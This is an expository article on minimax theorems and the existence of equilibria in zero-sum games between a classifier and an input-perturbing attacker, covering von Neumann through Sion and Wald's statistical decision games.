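# Minimax theorems and the existence of equilibria in adversarial classification games

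## The game between a classifier and an attacker

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an e-mail, one label from a fixed list. Neural-network classifiers can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause a mistake. Adversarial examples also occur outside image files. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) mentions stickers that mislead stop-sign recognition and voice commands that people cannot hear.

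Adversarial classification can be studied as a game between a defender, who chooses a classifier, and an attacker, who alters the inputs. Every error counts as a loss for the defender and an equal gain for the attacker, so the game is zero-sum. In practice the defender usually moves first, as when a company releases a model and attackers then look for its weak points. Much of the mathematics concerns whether moving first puts the defender at a disadvantage. The answer depends on which classifiers the defender may choose from and whether the players may act at random.

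### Adversarial risk

Let $P$ be the data distribution over pairs $(x,y)$ of an input and its true label. The 0-1 loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ equals 1 if the classifier $f$ mislabels $x$ and 0 otherwise. The risk of $f$ is the average of this loss over $P$, which is its error rate.

The attacker may replace $x$ by any $x'$ whose distance $d(x,x')$ from $x$ is at most a budget $\varepsilon$, which roughly stands for the largest change a person would fail to notice. For the CIFAR datasets of small colour photographs, *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.031 as a typical budget when distance means the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is about 8 steps out of 255. When distance means the Euclidean length of the whole change, the paper gives 0.4 to 0.8.

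The adversarial risk of $f$ is its expected loss when the attacker moves every input, within the budget, to where it does most harm:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\,\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

The supremum inside the brackets is the highest loss within the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around one data point, and the expectation averages this value over the data. With the 0-1 loss, the supremum is 1 if $f$ misclassifies any point in the ball and 0 otherwise, so setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the ordinary error rate.

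*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) uses a geometric picture throughout for two classes, labelled $-1$ and $+1$. If the region where $f$ outputs $-1$ is thickened by $\varepsilon$ on all sides, every data point with label $+1$ inside the thickened region counts as an error. The same holds with the labels exchanged. A point that $f$ labels correctly therefore still counts as an error if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary.

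So even the best possible classifier for clean data can have a positive adversarial risk. According to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022), a risk of zero is possible only if the two classes do not overlap and lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. This is partly because the formula keeps the original label $y$ wherever $x'$ lands, a convention called "constant-in-the-ball". An alternative, "exact-in-the-ball", compares the classifier's answer at $x'$ with the correct label for $x'$, so a perfect classifier would make no errors. The minimax theorems for this game use the constant-in-the-ball convention.

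Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took minimising adversarial risk as the goal of adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs. They replaced the 0-1 loss with a smooth surrogate loss, and traced min-max problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In their reading, the inner maximisation is the attack on a given network, and the outer minimisation is the training of a network against such attacks. This formulation is attractive because an adversarial loss close to zero guarantees that attacks within the budget, including attacks not yet invented, fail on nearly all the data.

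The strength of the guarantee depends on the set of classifiers the defender can choose from, called the hypothesis class and written $\mathcal{H}$ below. It might contain all networks of a certain architecture, or all measurable functions, where "measurable" is a technical condition that makes the averages well defined. A classifier with the lowest adversarial risk among all measurable ones is an adversarial Bayes classifier. Enlarging the class cannot raise the lowest adversarial risk the defender can achieve. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) points out that the lowest risk over all measurable classifiers is therefore a lower bound for every smaller class and a benchmark for trained models.

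### Three descriptions of the attacker

In the formula for adversarial risk, the attacker picks one destination for each data point separately. Pinot and colleagues write such an attack as one function $T_y$ for each label $y$, which moves an input $x$ with that label to a point $T_y(x)$ at most $\varepsilon$ away. An attacker could also choose a probability distribution over the ball around each data point and draw the destination from it.

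It is also possible to ignore the individual moves and look only at the distribution of the data after the attack. Write $P_y$ for the part of $P$ that carries label $y$. The reachable set is then

$$\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)=\{\,Q:\ W_\infty(P_y,Q_y)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every label } y\,\},$$

where $W_\infty$ is the infinity-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest distance $r$ such that one can rearrange the first distribution into the second without carrying any of its mass farther than $r$. (If the two parts have different total mass, no rearrangement exists and the distance is infinite, so the attacker cannot change how common each label is.) Kim and Kwon express the same constraint as a price list. Moving a point costs nothing up to $\varepsilon$ and infinitely much beyond it, and changing a label always costs infinitely much.

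Other Wasserstein distances limit the average distance travelled and would let the attacker move a few points very far. The infinity version is the one that matches a budget for each input. A lemma in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) already contained the link, for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}R(f,Q),\qquad R(f,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

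If the attacker moves $x$ at random, the expected loss is an average over points in the ball, so it cannot exceed the largest loss there. Conversely, the attacker can send each point to where the loss is largest, or as close to the largest as desired, and the resulting distribution is in the reachable set. Randomising therefore does not help the attacker against a fixed classifier. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proved the equality for randomised classifiers as well, and Pydi and Jog worked out the conditions on the loss under which all these descriptions agree.

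The two descriptions of the attacker stop being interchangeable when the attacker has to commit before seeing the classifier. Suppose that much of the data sits at a single point. A function $T_y$ must send all of it to the same place, whereas a random move can split it between two places and so work against two different classifiers at once. With random moves, the set of reachable distributions is convex, meaning that an average of two reachable distributions is also reachable. Meunier and colleagues showed that it is also compact, which means roughly that a sequence of ever better attacks has a limit that is itself a permissible attack. Minimax theorems require properties of this kind, which is the main reason to describe the attacker by distributions.

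### The order of moves

With $R(f,Q)$ as the payoff, the game has two natural outcomes. If the defender commits first and the attacker replies, the result is the min-max,

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}R(f,Q),$$

which is the lowest adversarial risk in the class. If the attacker commits first and the defender replies, it is the max-min,

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P)}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal{H}}R(f,Q).$$

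(Where no best choice exists, an infimum or supremum takes the place of the minimum or maximum.) The max-min can never exceed the min-max. For any $f$ and any $Q$,

$$\min_{f'}R(f',Q)\ \le\ R(f,Q)\ \le\ \max_{Q'}R(f,Q'),$$

and since the left side depends only on $Q$ and the right side only on $f$, the inequality survives when the attacker picks the best $Q$ and the defender the best $f$. In plain words, it is never a disadvantage to see the opponent's choice before making one's own. The difference between the two outcomes is the duality gap. When it is zero, their common amount is the value of the game, and the order of moves makes no difference.

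An equilibrium, also known as a Nash equilibrium or a saddle point, is a pair $(f^*,Q^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing alone:

$$R(f^*,Q)\ \le\ R(f^*,Q^*)\ \le\ R(f,Q^*)\qquad\text{for all } f\in\mathcal{H},\ Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P).$$

If an equilibrium $(f^*,Q^*)$ exists, the gap is zero, because the attacker cannot raise the risk above $R(f^*,Q^*)$ against $f^*$, and the defender cannot lower it below that value against $Q^*$. Conversely, a zero gap yields an equilibrium only if both players have a best choice. Otherwise, there are only pairs from which neither player can gain more than some small amount.

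An equilibrium is pure if neither player randomises, and mixed if either player may. The defender randomises by using a randomised classifier, which draws one of several models afresh for each input. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, and so maximises the chance of an error at each data point.

### An example with two classifiers

Meunier and colleagues give a small problem on a line in which the order of moves matters a great deal. Half of the data sits at 0 and has label $-1$. A quarter sits at $-1$ and another quarter at $+1$, and both of these have label $+1$. The budget is 1, just enough to carry a point from the centre to either side or from either side to the centre. The defender has two classifiers,

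$$f_1(x)=-x-\tfrac12\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(x)=x-\tfrac12,$$

and the sign of $f(x)$ is the label, with zero counting as an error. So $f_1$ answers $+1$ only to the left of $-1/2$, and $f_2$ only to the right of $+1/2$. With no attacker each has an error rate of 1/4, since $f_1$ gets the point at $+1$ wrong and $f_2$ the point at $-1$.

The attacker begins by moving both outer points to 0. Either classifier answers $-1$ there, so half of the mass is lost to the defender at once. What remains is the point at 0. Moving it left to $-1$ fools $f_1$ but not $f_2$, and moving it right to $+1$ fools $f_2$ but not $f_1$. The risks are:

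| | Point at 0 moves left | Point at 0 moves right |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $f_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |

If the defender commits first, the attacker looks along the chosen row and finds a 1, so the pure min-max is 1. Every input gets the wrong label. If the attacker commits first to moving the point one way, the defender looks down that column and finds a 1/2, so the pure max-min is 1/2. The duality gap is 1/2, and there is no pure equilibrium. Whichever cell the players start from, one of them wants to switch, then the other does, and so on round the table. (If both may toss a fair coin, the two outcomes meet at 3/4.)

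The gap comes from both the hypothesis class and the data. A classifier that answers $-1$ everywhere is wrong on half the mass, whatever the attacker does. No classifier can guarantee a lower error, because the attacker can move all the data to 0, where either answer is wrong half the time. If the defender could also use this constant classifier, the game would have a pure equilibrium with value 1/2.

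### What a zero gap is good for

Suppose an attack $Q$, fixed without looking at any classifier, produces data on which every classifier in the class has an error rate of at least $b$. Then every classifier in the class has an adversarial risk of at least $b$, because the attacker could always have used $Q$. This argument is valid whether or not there is a gap. If the gap is zero, some fixed attack, or a sequence of them, gives a lower bound equal to the lowest adversarial risk that classifiers in the class can reach or approach, so there is no need to look for a classifier that does better. In the example, moving the point at 0 to the left shows only that both classifiers have an adversarial risk of at least 1/2, although the actual value is 1.

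An equilibrium also makes the best defence easier to interpret. The classifier $f^*$ has the lowest ordinary error rate on the distribution $Q^*$, so finding it is partly a standard classification problem on altered data. The problem is not entirely standard, because another classifier can match that error rate on $Q^*$ and still have a higher adversarial risk. In the example, if the attacker sends half of the mass at 0 each way, $f_1$ and $f_2$ both have an error rate of 3/4, yet each has an adversarial risk of 1 when used alone.

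When the gap is zero, an optimal fixed attack is a worst-case attack against every optimal classifier. Frank and Niles-Weed proved a result of this type for surrogate losses with two classes, and suggest that it may explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. If so, the strongest attacks depend more on the data than on any particular model. The suggestion is plausible, but the theorem concerns exact minimisers, and a trained network may not be close to one.

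Adversarial risk makes sense without an equilibrium. Minimizing it is already the min-max problem, which has the realistic order of moves. In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) emphasize that adversarial training is a sequential game in which the classifier moves first. They argue that equilibrium, a concept from simultaneous games, is often the wrong standard for it. Their example of a smooth game with no pure equilibrium has payoff $\sin(x+y)$, where one player picks $x$ to minimize it and the other picks $y$ to maximize it. Whoever moves second can always get their best possible payoff, so the min-max is 1 and the max-min is $-1$.

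A best first move can still exist. Jin and colleagues show that it always does when the payoff is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets in finitely many dimensions. In *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) prove a corresponding result for neural networks of fixed width and depth, where they note that an ordinary Nash equilibrium does not exist. Their solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best choice for a leader who expects the follower to reply as well as possible. It gives the network that adversarial training is meant to find. Computing the best first move is NP-hard in general.

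## Minimax theorems from von Neumann to Sion

A minimax theorem states conditions under which the duality gap of a game is zero. Most of these theorems are older than machine learning and concern two-player zero-sum games in general. One player chooses $w$ from a set $W$ to make a payoff $F(w,u)$ small, and the other chooses $u$ from a set $U$ to make it large. In adversarial classification, $w$ is the classifier, $u$ is the attack and $F$ is the risk.

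Half of the result needs no conditions, since the max-min never exceeds the min-max in any such game. The work in every minimax theorem goes into the reverse inequality,

$$\inf_{w}\sup_{u}F(w,u)\ \le\ \sup_{u}\inf_{w}F(w,u),$$

which says that the player who commits first loses nothing by it.

### Finite games

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928. Suppose that the minimiser has $m$ pure strategies and the maximiser $n$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the payoff when they play row $i$ and column $j$ of a table. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, $p$ for the rows or $q$ for the columns, and the expected payoff is $p^\top Aq=\sum_{i,j}p_iA_{ij}q_j$. Von Neumann's theorem is that

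$$\min_{p}\max_{q}\,p^\top Aq\;=\;\max_{q}\min_{p}\,p^\top Aq .$$

Both players have an optimal strategy here, so every finite game has a mixed equilibrium.

Von Neumann's own proof was long. According to *Von Neumann’s minimax theorem* (2024), Jean Ville found a much shorter one in 1938, based on a result about systems of linear inequalities known as Farkas' lemma, and von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern printed Ville's proof in their 1944 book on game theory. Today the usual route is linear programming, the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. The minimiser only has to guard against single columns, because an average over columns cannot exceed the largest of them. The minimiser's problem is therefore

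$$\text{minimise } t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_iA_{ij}\le t\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad p_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i p_i=1,$$

and the maximiser's is

$$\text{maximise } s\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j A_{ij}q_j\ge s\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad q_j\ge0,\quad \sum_j q_j=1.$$

Each of these programs is the dual of the other. Both have a finite optimum, so the two optima are equal by the strong duality theorem of linear programming.

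A geometric argument shows why. Let $c$ be a number just below the minimiser's optimum. Every $p$ gives a vector of $n$ expected payoffs, one for each column, and together these vectors form a convex polytope. Each vector has at least one coordinate above $c$, because otherwise the minimiser could do better than the optimum. The polytope therefore does not meet the region where all coordinates are at most $c$, and since both sets are convex, a hyperplane separates them. The region is unbounded in every negative coordinate direction, so the vector perpendicular to the hyperplane has no negative coordinate, and rescaling it gives a list of probabilities $q$. This $q$ earns the maximiser more than $c$ against every row. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily close to the minimiser's optimum, the two optima coincide.

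In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2022) points out that the minimax theorem follows easily from linear programming duality, but that George Dantzig's 1951 proof of the converse, which is the standard one, is incomplete. Von Stengel gives a correct proof.

The theorem settles the example with the two classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$. The attacker there has infinitely many places to send the point at 0, but only two kinds of move matter. With its label of $-1$, the point fools $f_1$ at or to the left of $-1/2$ and fools $f_2$ at or to the right of $+1/2$, so no destination fools both. If the defender plays $f_1$ with probability $p$, the expected loss is

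$$\tfrac{1+p}{2}\ \text{ when the point moves left,}\qquad 1-\tfrac{p}{2}\ \text{ when it moves right.}$$

The first expression rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they cross, at $p=1/2$, with a loss of $3/4$. If the attacker moves the point left with probability $q$, the losses of $f_1$ and $f_2$ are $(1+q)/2$ and $1-q/2$, and the smaller of these is largest at $q=1/2$, where it is also $3/4$. The value of the game is therefore $3/4$, because the defender can hold the loss to that level and the attacker can force it that high.

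### From finite to infinite games

Few classification problems reduce to a small payoff table, because a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ usually contains infinitely many points and the weights of a network vary continuously. Ville extended the minimax theorem beyond finite games in 1938. By his result, as stated in *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory* (Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán, 2002), the gap is zero in mixed strategies when both sets of pure strategies are compact subsets of metric spaces and the payoff is continuous. In a finite-dimensional space, compact means closed and bounded.

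Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, reached a stronger conclusion. The hypotheses are that

- each player's set of pure strategies is a compact Hausdorff space (one in which any two distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods);
- each payoff is a real-valued function, continuous in all the players' choices together;
- the players may use any mixed strategy, meaning any regular probability measure on their set.

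Every such game with a finite number of players has a mixed equilibrium, whether or not it is zero-sum. In the two-player zero-sum case, this implies that the gap is zero. The proof assigns to every pair of mixed strategies the set of best replies to it. These sets are non-empty, convex and closed. The space of mixed strategies is compact because no probability is lost in the limit on a compact space. A fixed-point theorem then gives a pair that belongs to its own set of best replies and is therefore an equilibrium.

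Continuity is a restrictive assumption for classifiers because the 0-1 loss jumps at the decision boundary. *Minimax Theorem for Upper and Lower Semicontinuous Payoffs*, a memorandum from the research organisation RAND, shows that the minimax theorem holds for zero-sum games on compact metric spaces if the payoff is either upper or lower semicontinuous. A function is lower semicontinuous if its value at a point is never above the limit of its values along any sequence approaching that point, so it takes the lower value wherever it jumps, while an upper semicontinuous function takes the higher one.

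Randomisation does the same job in all these results. It turns an arbitrary set of strategies into a convex one and makes the expected payoff linear in each player's probabilities. Ky Fan asked what remains if the sets have no linear structure to begin with. Fan, in *Minimax Theorems*, a report of December 1952 that appeared as a journal article the next year, calls a payoff convex on $W$ if for any $w_1$, $w_2$ and any weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ there is a single $w_0$ in $W$ with

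$$F(w_0,u)\ \le\ \lambda F(w_1,u)+(1-\lambda)F(w_2,u)\qquad\text{for all } u\in U.$$

Later authors call this property "convexlike", and the mirror image for the maximiser "concavelike". If $W$ is a compact Hausdorff space, $F$ is lower semicontinuous in $w$ for every $u$, and $F$ is convexlike in $w$ and concavelike in $u$, then

$$\min_{w}\sup_{u}F(w,u)=\sup_{u}\min_{w}F(w,u),$$

and $U$ may be any set at all. (For a proof of a simplified version at undergraduate level, see Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*.)

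Frenk and colleagues interpret Fan's condition in terms of games as meaning that, for any mixed strategy, some pure strategy does at least as well whatever the opponent plays. A defender whose hypothesis class has this property gains nothing from randomising. The class $\{f_1,f_2\}$ lacks it, because choosing between the two classifiers with a fair coin does better than $f_1$ when the point at 0 moves left and better than $f_2$ when it moves right.

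The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adding the classifier that always answers $-1$ gives the example a pure equilibrium, yet this classifier does not dominate the coin toss either: on unattacked data it has an error rate of 1/2 and the coin toss only 1/4. Fan's report contains a sharper test that covers such cases. If both sets are compact and the payoff is lower semicontinuous in $w$ and upper semicontinuous in $u$, the pure min-max and max-min are equal exactly when, for any finite lists $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and $u_1,\dots,u_m$, some $w_0$ and $u_0$ satisfy

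$$F(w_0,u_k)\le F(w_i,u_0)\qquad\text{for all } i \text{ and } k.$$

In the example, one can take $w_0$ to be the constant classifier and $u_0$ to be the attack that sends all the data to 0. Both sides then equal 1/2, whatever is on the lists.

Frenk and colleagues show that the theorems of von Neumann, Ville, Fan and several others can be derived from one another using only elementary facts about compact sets, so the finite theorem already contains most of the content of the more general ones.

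### Sion's theorem

By the 1950s there were two families of generalisations of von Neumann's theorem. Proofs in the first family separated convex sets by a hyperplane, as in the proof above, and needed payoffs that were convex in one variable and concave in the other. Proofs in the second used fixed points and needed only a weaker form of convexity, but required continuity. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, combined the weaker convexity assumption of the second family with the weaker continuity assumption of the first. In its most useful form, which requires only one of the two sets to be compact, the theorem reads as follows.

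Let $W$ be a compact convex subset of a linear topological space and $U$ a convex subset of another. Suppose that

- for every $u$, the function $w\mapsto F(w,u)$ is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex;
- for every $w$, the function $u\mapsto F(w,u)$ is upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave.

Then $\min_{w}\sup_{u}F(w,u)=\sup_{u}\min_{w}F(w,u)$.

A function is quasi-convex if, for every number $c$, the points where it is at most $c$ form a convex set. On a line, this means that the function never rises and then falls again. For example, $\sqrt{|w|}$ is quasi-convex but not convex. A function is quasi-concave if its negative is quasi-convex. The relaxation from convexity to quasi-convexity is less useful for average losses than it seems, because a sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. For example, $\sqrt{|w|}+\sqrt{|w-1|}$ has separate minima at 0 and 1. A risk is an average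 over data points, so it need not be quasi-convex even if the loss at each point is.

Often only one player's strategy set is compact. In adversarial classification, the reachable set is compact and convex, but a class of networks with unbounded weights is not compact. Exchanging the players' roles gives a version of the theorem that requires only the maximiser's set to be compact.

Sion's proof used a topological result on coverings of a simplex. *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (Komiya, 1988) uses only the fact that a line segment is connected. For any $c$ below the min-max, the aim is to find a single $u_0$ with $F(w,u_0)>c$ for every $w$, since the max-min then also exceeds $c$.

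For each $u$, let $C(u)$ be the set of $w$ with $F(w,u)\le c$. No $w$ belongs to all of these sets, because for every $w$ there is some $u$ with $F(w,u)>c$. The sets are closed, by lower semicontinuity, and $W$ is compact, so some finite collection $C(u_1),\dots,C(u_n)$ has no point in common. The remaining step is to merge the strategies $u_1,\dots,u_n$ into one.

Suppose first that there are only two points, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and assume, for a contradiction, that $C(z)$ is non-empty for every $z$ on the segment between them. Let $C'(u)$ be the set of $w$ with $F(w,u)\le c'$, where $c'>c$ is close enough to $c$ that $C'(u_1)$ and $C'(u_2)$ are still disjoint. Since $F$ is quasi-concave in $u$, $F(w,z)$ is at least the smaller of $F(w,u_1)$ and $F(w,u_2)$, so $C'(z)$ lies inside the union of $C'(u_1)$ and $C'(u_2)$. Since $F$ is quasi-convex in $w$, $C'(z)$ is convex, and therefore connected,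 so it lies inside one of the two.

This sorts the points of the segment into two groups, with $u_1$ in the first and $u_2$ in the second. Both groups are closed because $F$ is upper semicontinuous in $u$. To see this for the first group, suppose its points $z_k$ converge to $z$, and let $w$ be any point of $C(z)$. Since $F(w,z)\le c<c'$, we have $F(w,z_k)<c'$ once $z_k$ is close to $z$, so $w$ is in $C'(u_1)$ and $z$ is in the first group. A segment cannot be split into two closed, non-empty groups with no common point. Hence $C(z)$ is empty for some $z$, which means $F(w,z)>c$ for every $w$.

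With more than two strategies, the points of $W$ where $u_n$ has payoff at most $c$ form a compact convex set. One first merges $u_1,\dots,u_{n-1}$ into a single strategy $u'$ whose payoff exceeds $c$ on this set, and then merges $u'$ with $u_n$.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

Concavity is the easiest condition to violate. Let a minimiser choose $w$ and a maximiser choose $u$, both in $[-1,1]$, with payoff $(w-u)^2$. The sets are compact and convex, and the payoff is continuous and convex in $w$, as the theorem requires. But the payoff is also convex in $u$, where the theorem requires quasi-concavity. If the minimiser moves first, its best choice is $w=0$ and the maximiser responds with $1$ or $-1$, so the min-max is 1. If the maximiser moves first, the minimiser copies its number, so the max-min is 0.

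Mixed strategies close this gap, by Glicksberg's theorem. If the maximiser plays $1$ and $-1$ with equal probability, the expected payoff is $w^2+1$. The minimiser cannot push this below 1, and achieves 1 by playing 0, without randomising. In general, a player may need to randomise only when their payoff lacks the right convexity.

Without compactness, the max-min and min-max can differ even when players randomise. In one example, each player names a positive integer, and the payoff is 1 if the maximiser's number is at least as large as the minimiser's and 0 otherwise. Whoever names a number first loses, and choosing at random does not help, as Holzman (2023) shows in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*. Any probability distribution on the integers puts almost all its mass below some number, so an opponent who knows the distribution can name that number and win with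 probability as close to 1 as desired. The max-min is therefore 0 and the min-max is 1, the widest gap possible with these payoffs. Abraham Wald proved that the two values also differ in a version with payoffs of 1, 0 and $-1$, which *Solution of Wald’s Game Using Loadings and Allowed Strategies* (2011) calls "pick the bigger integer".

This game meets the theorems' other requirements. Mixing makes the strategy sets convex and the payoff linear, and continuity is trivial on isolated points. But the strategy sets are not compact, because probability can escape to infinity. If the maximiser could also name "infinity", the maximiser's set would be compact in the natural sense. The maximiser would then always win, so the game would have the value 1, even though the minimiser's set would still not be compact.

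Holzman also proves that this is the only obstruction in games where every payoff is 0 or 1, as with the 0-1 loss on a single labelled point. Such a game and every smaller game formed by deleting strategies have zero gap in mixed strategies if and only if the original game contains no copy of the integer game. Steve Hanneke, Roi Livni and Shay Moran had earlier proved this for games with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex a class of classifiers is.

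An example in which the minimax equality fails for lack of continuity takes more care to construct. Sion's paper gives a simple one for pure strategies. One player chooses $u$ from $[0,1]$ to maximize the payoff, and the other chooses $w$ from $[0,1]$ to minimize it. The payoff is 0 when $u<1/2$ and $w=0$, or when $u\ge1/2$ and $w=1$, and it is 1 otherwise. It is quasi-convex in $w$ and quasi-concave in $u$, yet the max-min is 0 and the min-max is 1. The only condition of Sion's theorem that fails is upper semicontinuity in $u$, because the payoff drops from 1 to 0 at $u=1/2$ when $w=1$. The gap closes with mixed strategies, where each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability and the value is 1/2.

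In 1957 Sion and Philip Wolfe found a game on the same square that coin tosses cannot repair. As Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, set it out, the payoff is

$$F(w,u)=\begin{cases}\ \ 1 & \text{if } w<u \ \text{ or }\ w>u+\tfrac12,\\ \ \ 0 & \text{if } w=u \ \text{ or }\ w=u+\tfrac12,\\ -1 & \text{if } u<w<u+\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The minimiser wins if their number exceeds the maximiser's by less than 1/2. Over all mixed strategies, the max-min is $1/3$ and the min-max is $3/7$. The maximiser can secure $1/3$ by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each. The minimiser can keep the payoff to at most $3/7$ by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Neither player can do better when moving first.

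Against this strategy of the minimiser, the maximiser earns $3/7$ by playing a number just below 1/2, but only $1/7$ by playing exactly 1/2. The payoff falls at the limit, so it is not upper semicontinuous. It is not lower semicontinuous either, because when the maximiser plays 0, the payoff is $-1$ if the minimiser plays a number just below 1/2 and 0 if the minimiser plays 1/2 itself. Both players want to choose a number as close as possible to 1/2 without choosing 1/2 itself, and the player who moves second can always choose a closer one.

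If every tie goes to the same player, the payoff is semicontinuous, and the game has a value by the theorem in the RAND memorandum. In classification, counting a score of exactly zero as an error has a similar effect. It gives ties on the decision boundary to the attacker, which makes the 0-1 loss upper semicontinuous in the attacked input when the score is continuous.

To study such a game on a computer, one can restrict both players to a fine grid, since every finite game has a value. Aspect and Ewerhart did this and found that the value is $2/5$, inside the gap, when the grid divides the interval into an even number of steps, four or more. With an odd number, five or more, it is $3/7$, because no two grid points are exactly one half apart and one of the two lines of ties disappears. They then restored the line in three slightly different ways, each of which approaches the original payoff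 as the grid becomes finer, and obtained $2/5$, $1/3$ and $1/2$, the last of which lies outside the gap. When the payoff has jumps, a stable value on finer and finer grids is therefore weak evidence about the infinite game.

### A value without an equilibrium

A zero gap also leaves open whether either player has a best strategy. Take one input at $x=1$ with label $+1$ and a budget $\varepsilon<1$. The defender chooses any real number $w$, the classifier gives an input the score $wx$, and the loss is the two-class form of cross-entropy, $\log(1+e^{-wx})$. For positive $w$ the best attack is to move the input to $1-\varepsilon$, and the loss becomes

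$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-w(1-\varepsilon)}\big).$$

This tends to 0 as $w$ grows but never reaches it. If the attacker commits first, the input still has a positive position, and the defender can again make the loss as small as desired. The min-max and the max-min are both 0, so the game has a value, but it has no equilibrium because the defender can always do better with a larger $w$. If $w$ cannot exceed a bound $B$, the defender's best choice is $B$, the attacker's is $1-\varepsilon$, and these choices form an equilibrium.

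In Sion's theorem, the player with the compact strategy set has an optimal strategy, while the other may only have strategies that come arbitrarily close to optimal. If both sets are compact, both players have optimal strategies, as *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) notes in its statement of the theorem. For classification with mixtures of classifiers, Meunier and colleagues prove that an optimal attack $Q^*$ always exists, while an optimal mixture may not. They therefore work with a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium, which pairs $Q^*$ with a randomised classifier whose adversarial risk is at most $\delta$ above the value of the game. The possible lack of an optimal mixture matters little in practice, since a trained classifier is only approximately optimal anyway. It matters more for theorems that describe optimal classifiers, because they must first prove that one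 exists.

### Statistics as a game against nature

Wald brought minimax theorems into statistics. In Wald's framework, a statistician chooses a rule for turning data into a decision, and nature chooses the true state of the world, which determines the distribution of the data. Nature's payoff is the statistician's expected loss. A mixed strategy for nature is a probability distribution over states, which statisticians call a prior. The best reply to a prior is the Bayes rule, the rule with the lowest average loss under that prior.

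Nature's max-min strategy, known as the least favourable distribution, is the prior under which the Bayes rule has the greatest loss. When the game has a value, this loss equals the smallest worst-case loss that the statistician can guarantee or approach, using a randomised rule if necessary. If the statistician has an optimal rule, it is a Bayes rule for the least favourable distribution.

Suppose a statistician sees one toss of a coin and must say whether the coin is fair or has two heads. Tails shows that the coin is fair. After heads, always answering "two-headed" gives an error probability of 1/2 if the coin is fair, while always answering "fair" gives an error probability of 1 if it has two heads. The best deterministic rule therefore has a worst-case error of 1/2. A statistician who answers "two-headed" after heads with probability 2/3, and "fair" otherwise, has an error probability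 of 1/3 with either coin. No rule guarantees less, because if the coin is two-headed with prior probability 1/3, every rule is wrong at least a third of the time. This prior is the least favourable distribution.

Wald's minimax theorem of 1945 was made for such problems. It allows one player any set of strategies, provided that the other has finitely many. Dulmage and Peck's *Certain Infinite Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* adds the condition that the payoff is bounded. A problem with two possible coins, or any finite list of hypotheses, meets the finiteness condition however many decision rules there are. Frenk and colleagues credit the theorem with a fundamental role in the theory of statistical decisions.

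In later work on robust hypothesis testing, the statistician must distinguish two hypotheses that are each known only roughly, and nature picks one distribution from a convex set around each. *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (2026) uses Sion's theorem to show that a game of this type has a solution. The game's second variable is a number between 0 and 1, so its domain is compact and the sets of distributions need not be.

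Adversarial classification has the same form, with the reachable set as nature's choices and the optimal fixed attack $Q^*$ as the least favourable distribution. The opponent chooses inputs to cause errors, so a common objection to Wald's approach has less force here. The objection is that preparing for the worst prior may be needlessly pessimistic, because nature does not try to harm the statistician.

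## Equilibria in games about spam filters, 2004 to 2017

Spammers choose their messages to get past a filter, but their gain rarely equals the loss to the filter's owner. Rewriting a message takes effort and may weaken the sales pitch, without any matching gain for the owner. The owner may consider blocking one genuine e-mail far worse than letting through ten spam messages, while the spammer has no stake in genuine e-mail. Even so, researchers typically assumed a worst-case sender who wants to do the filter as much harm as possible, which makes the game zero-sum. A few models instead gave each player a separate payoff. The minimax theorems do not apply directly to these games, but the games can still have equilibria.

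### One round of best replies

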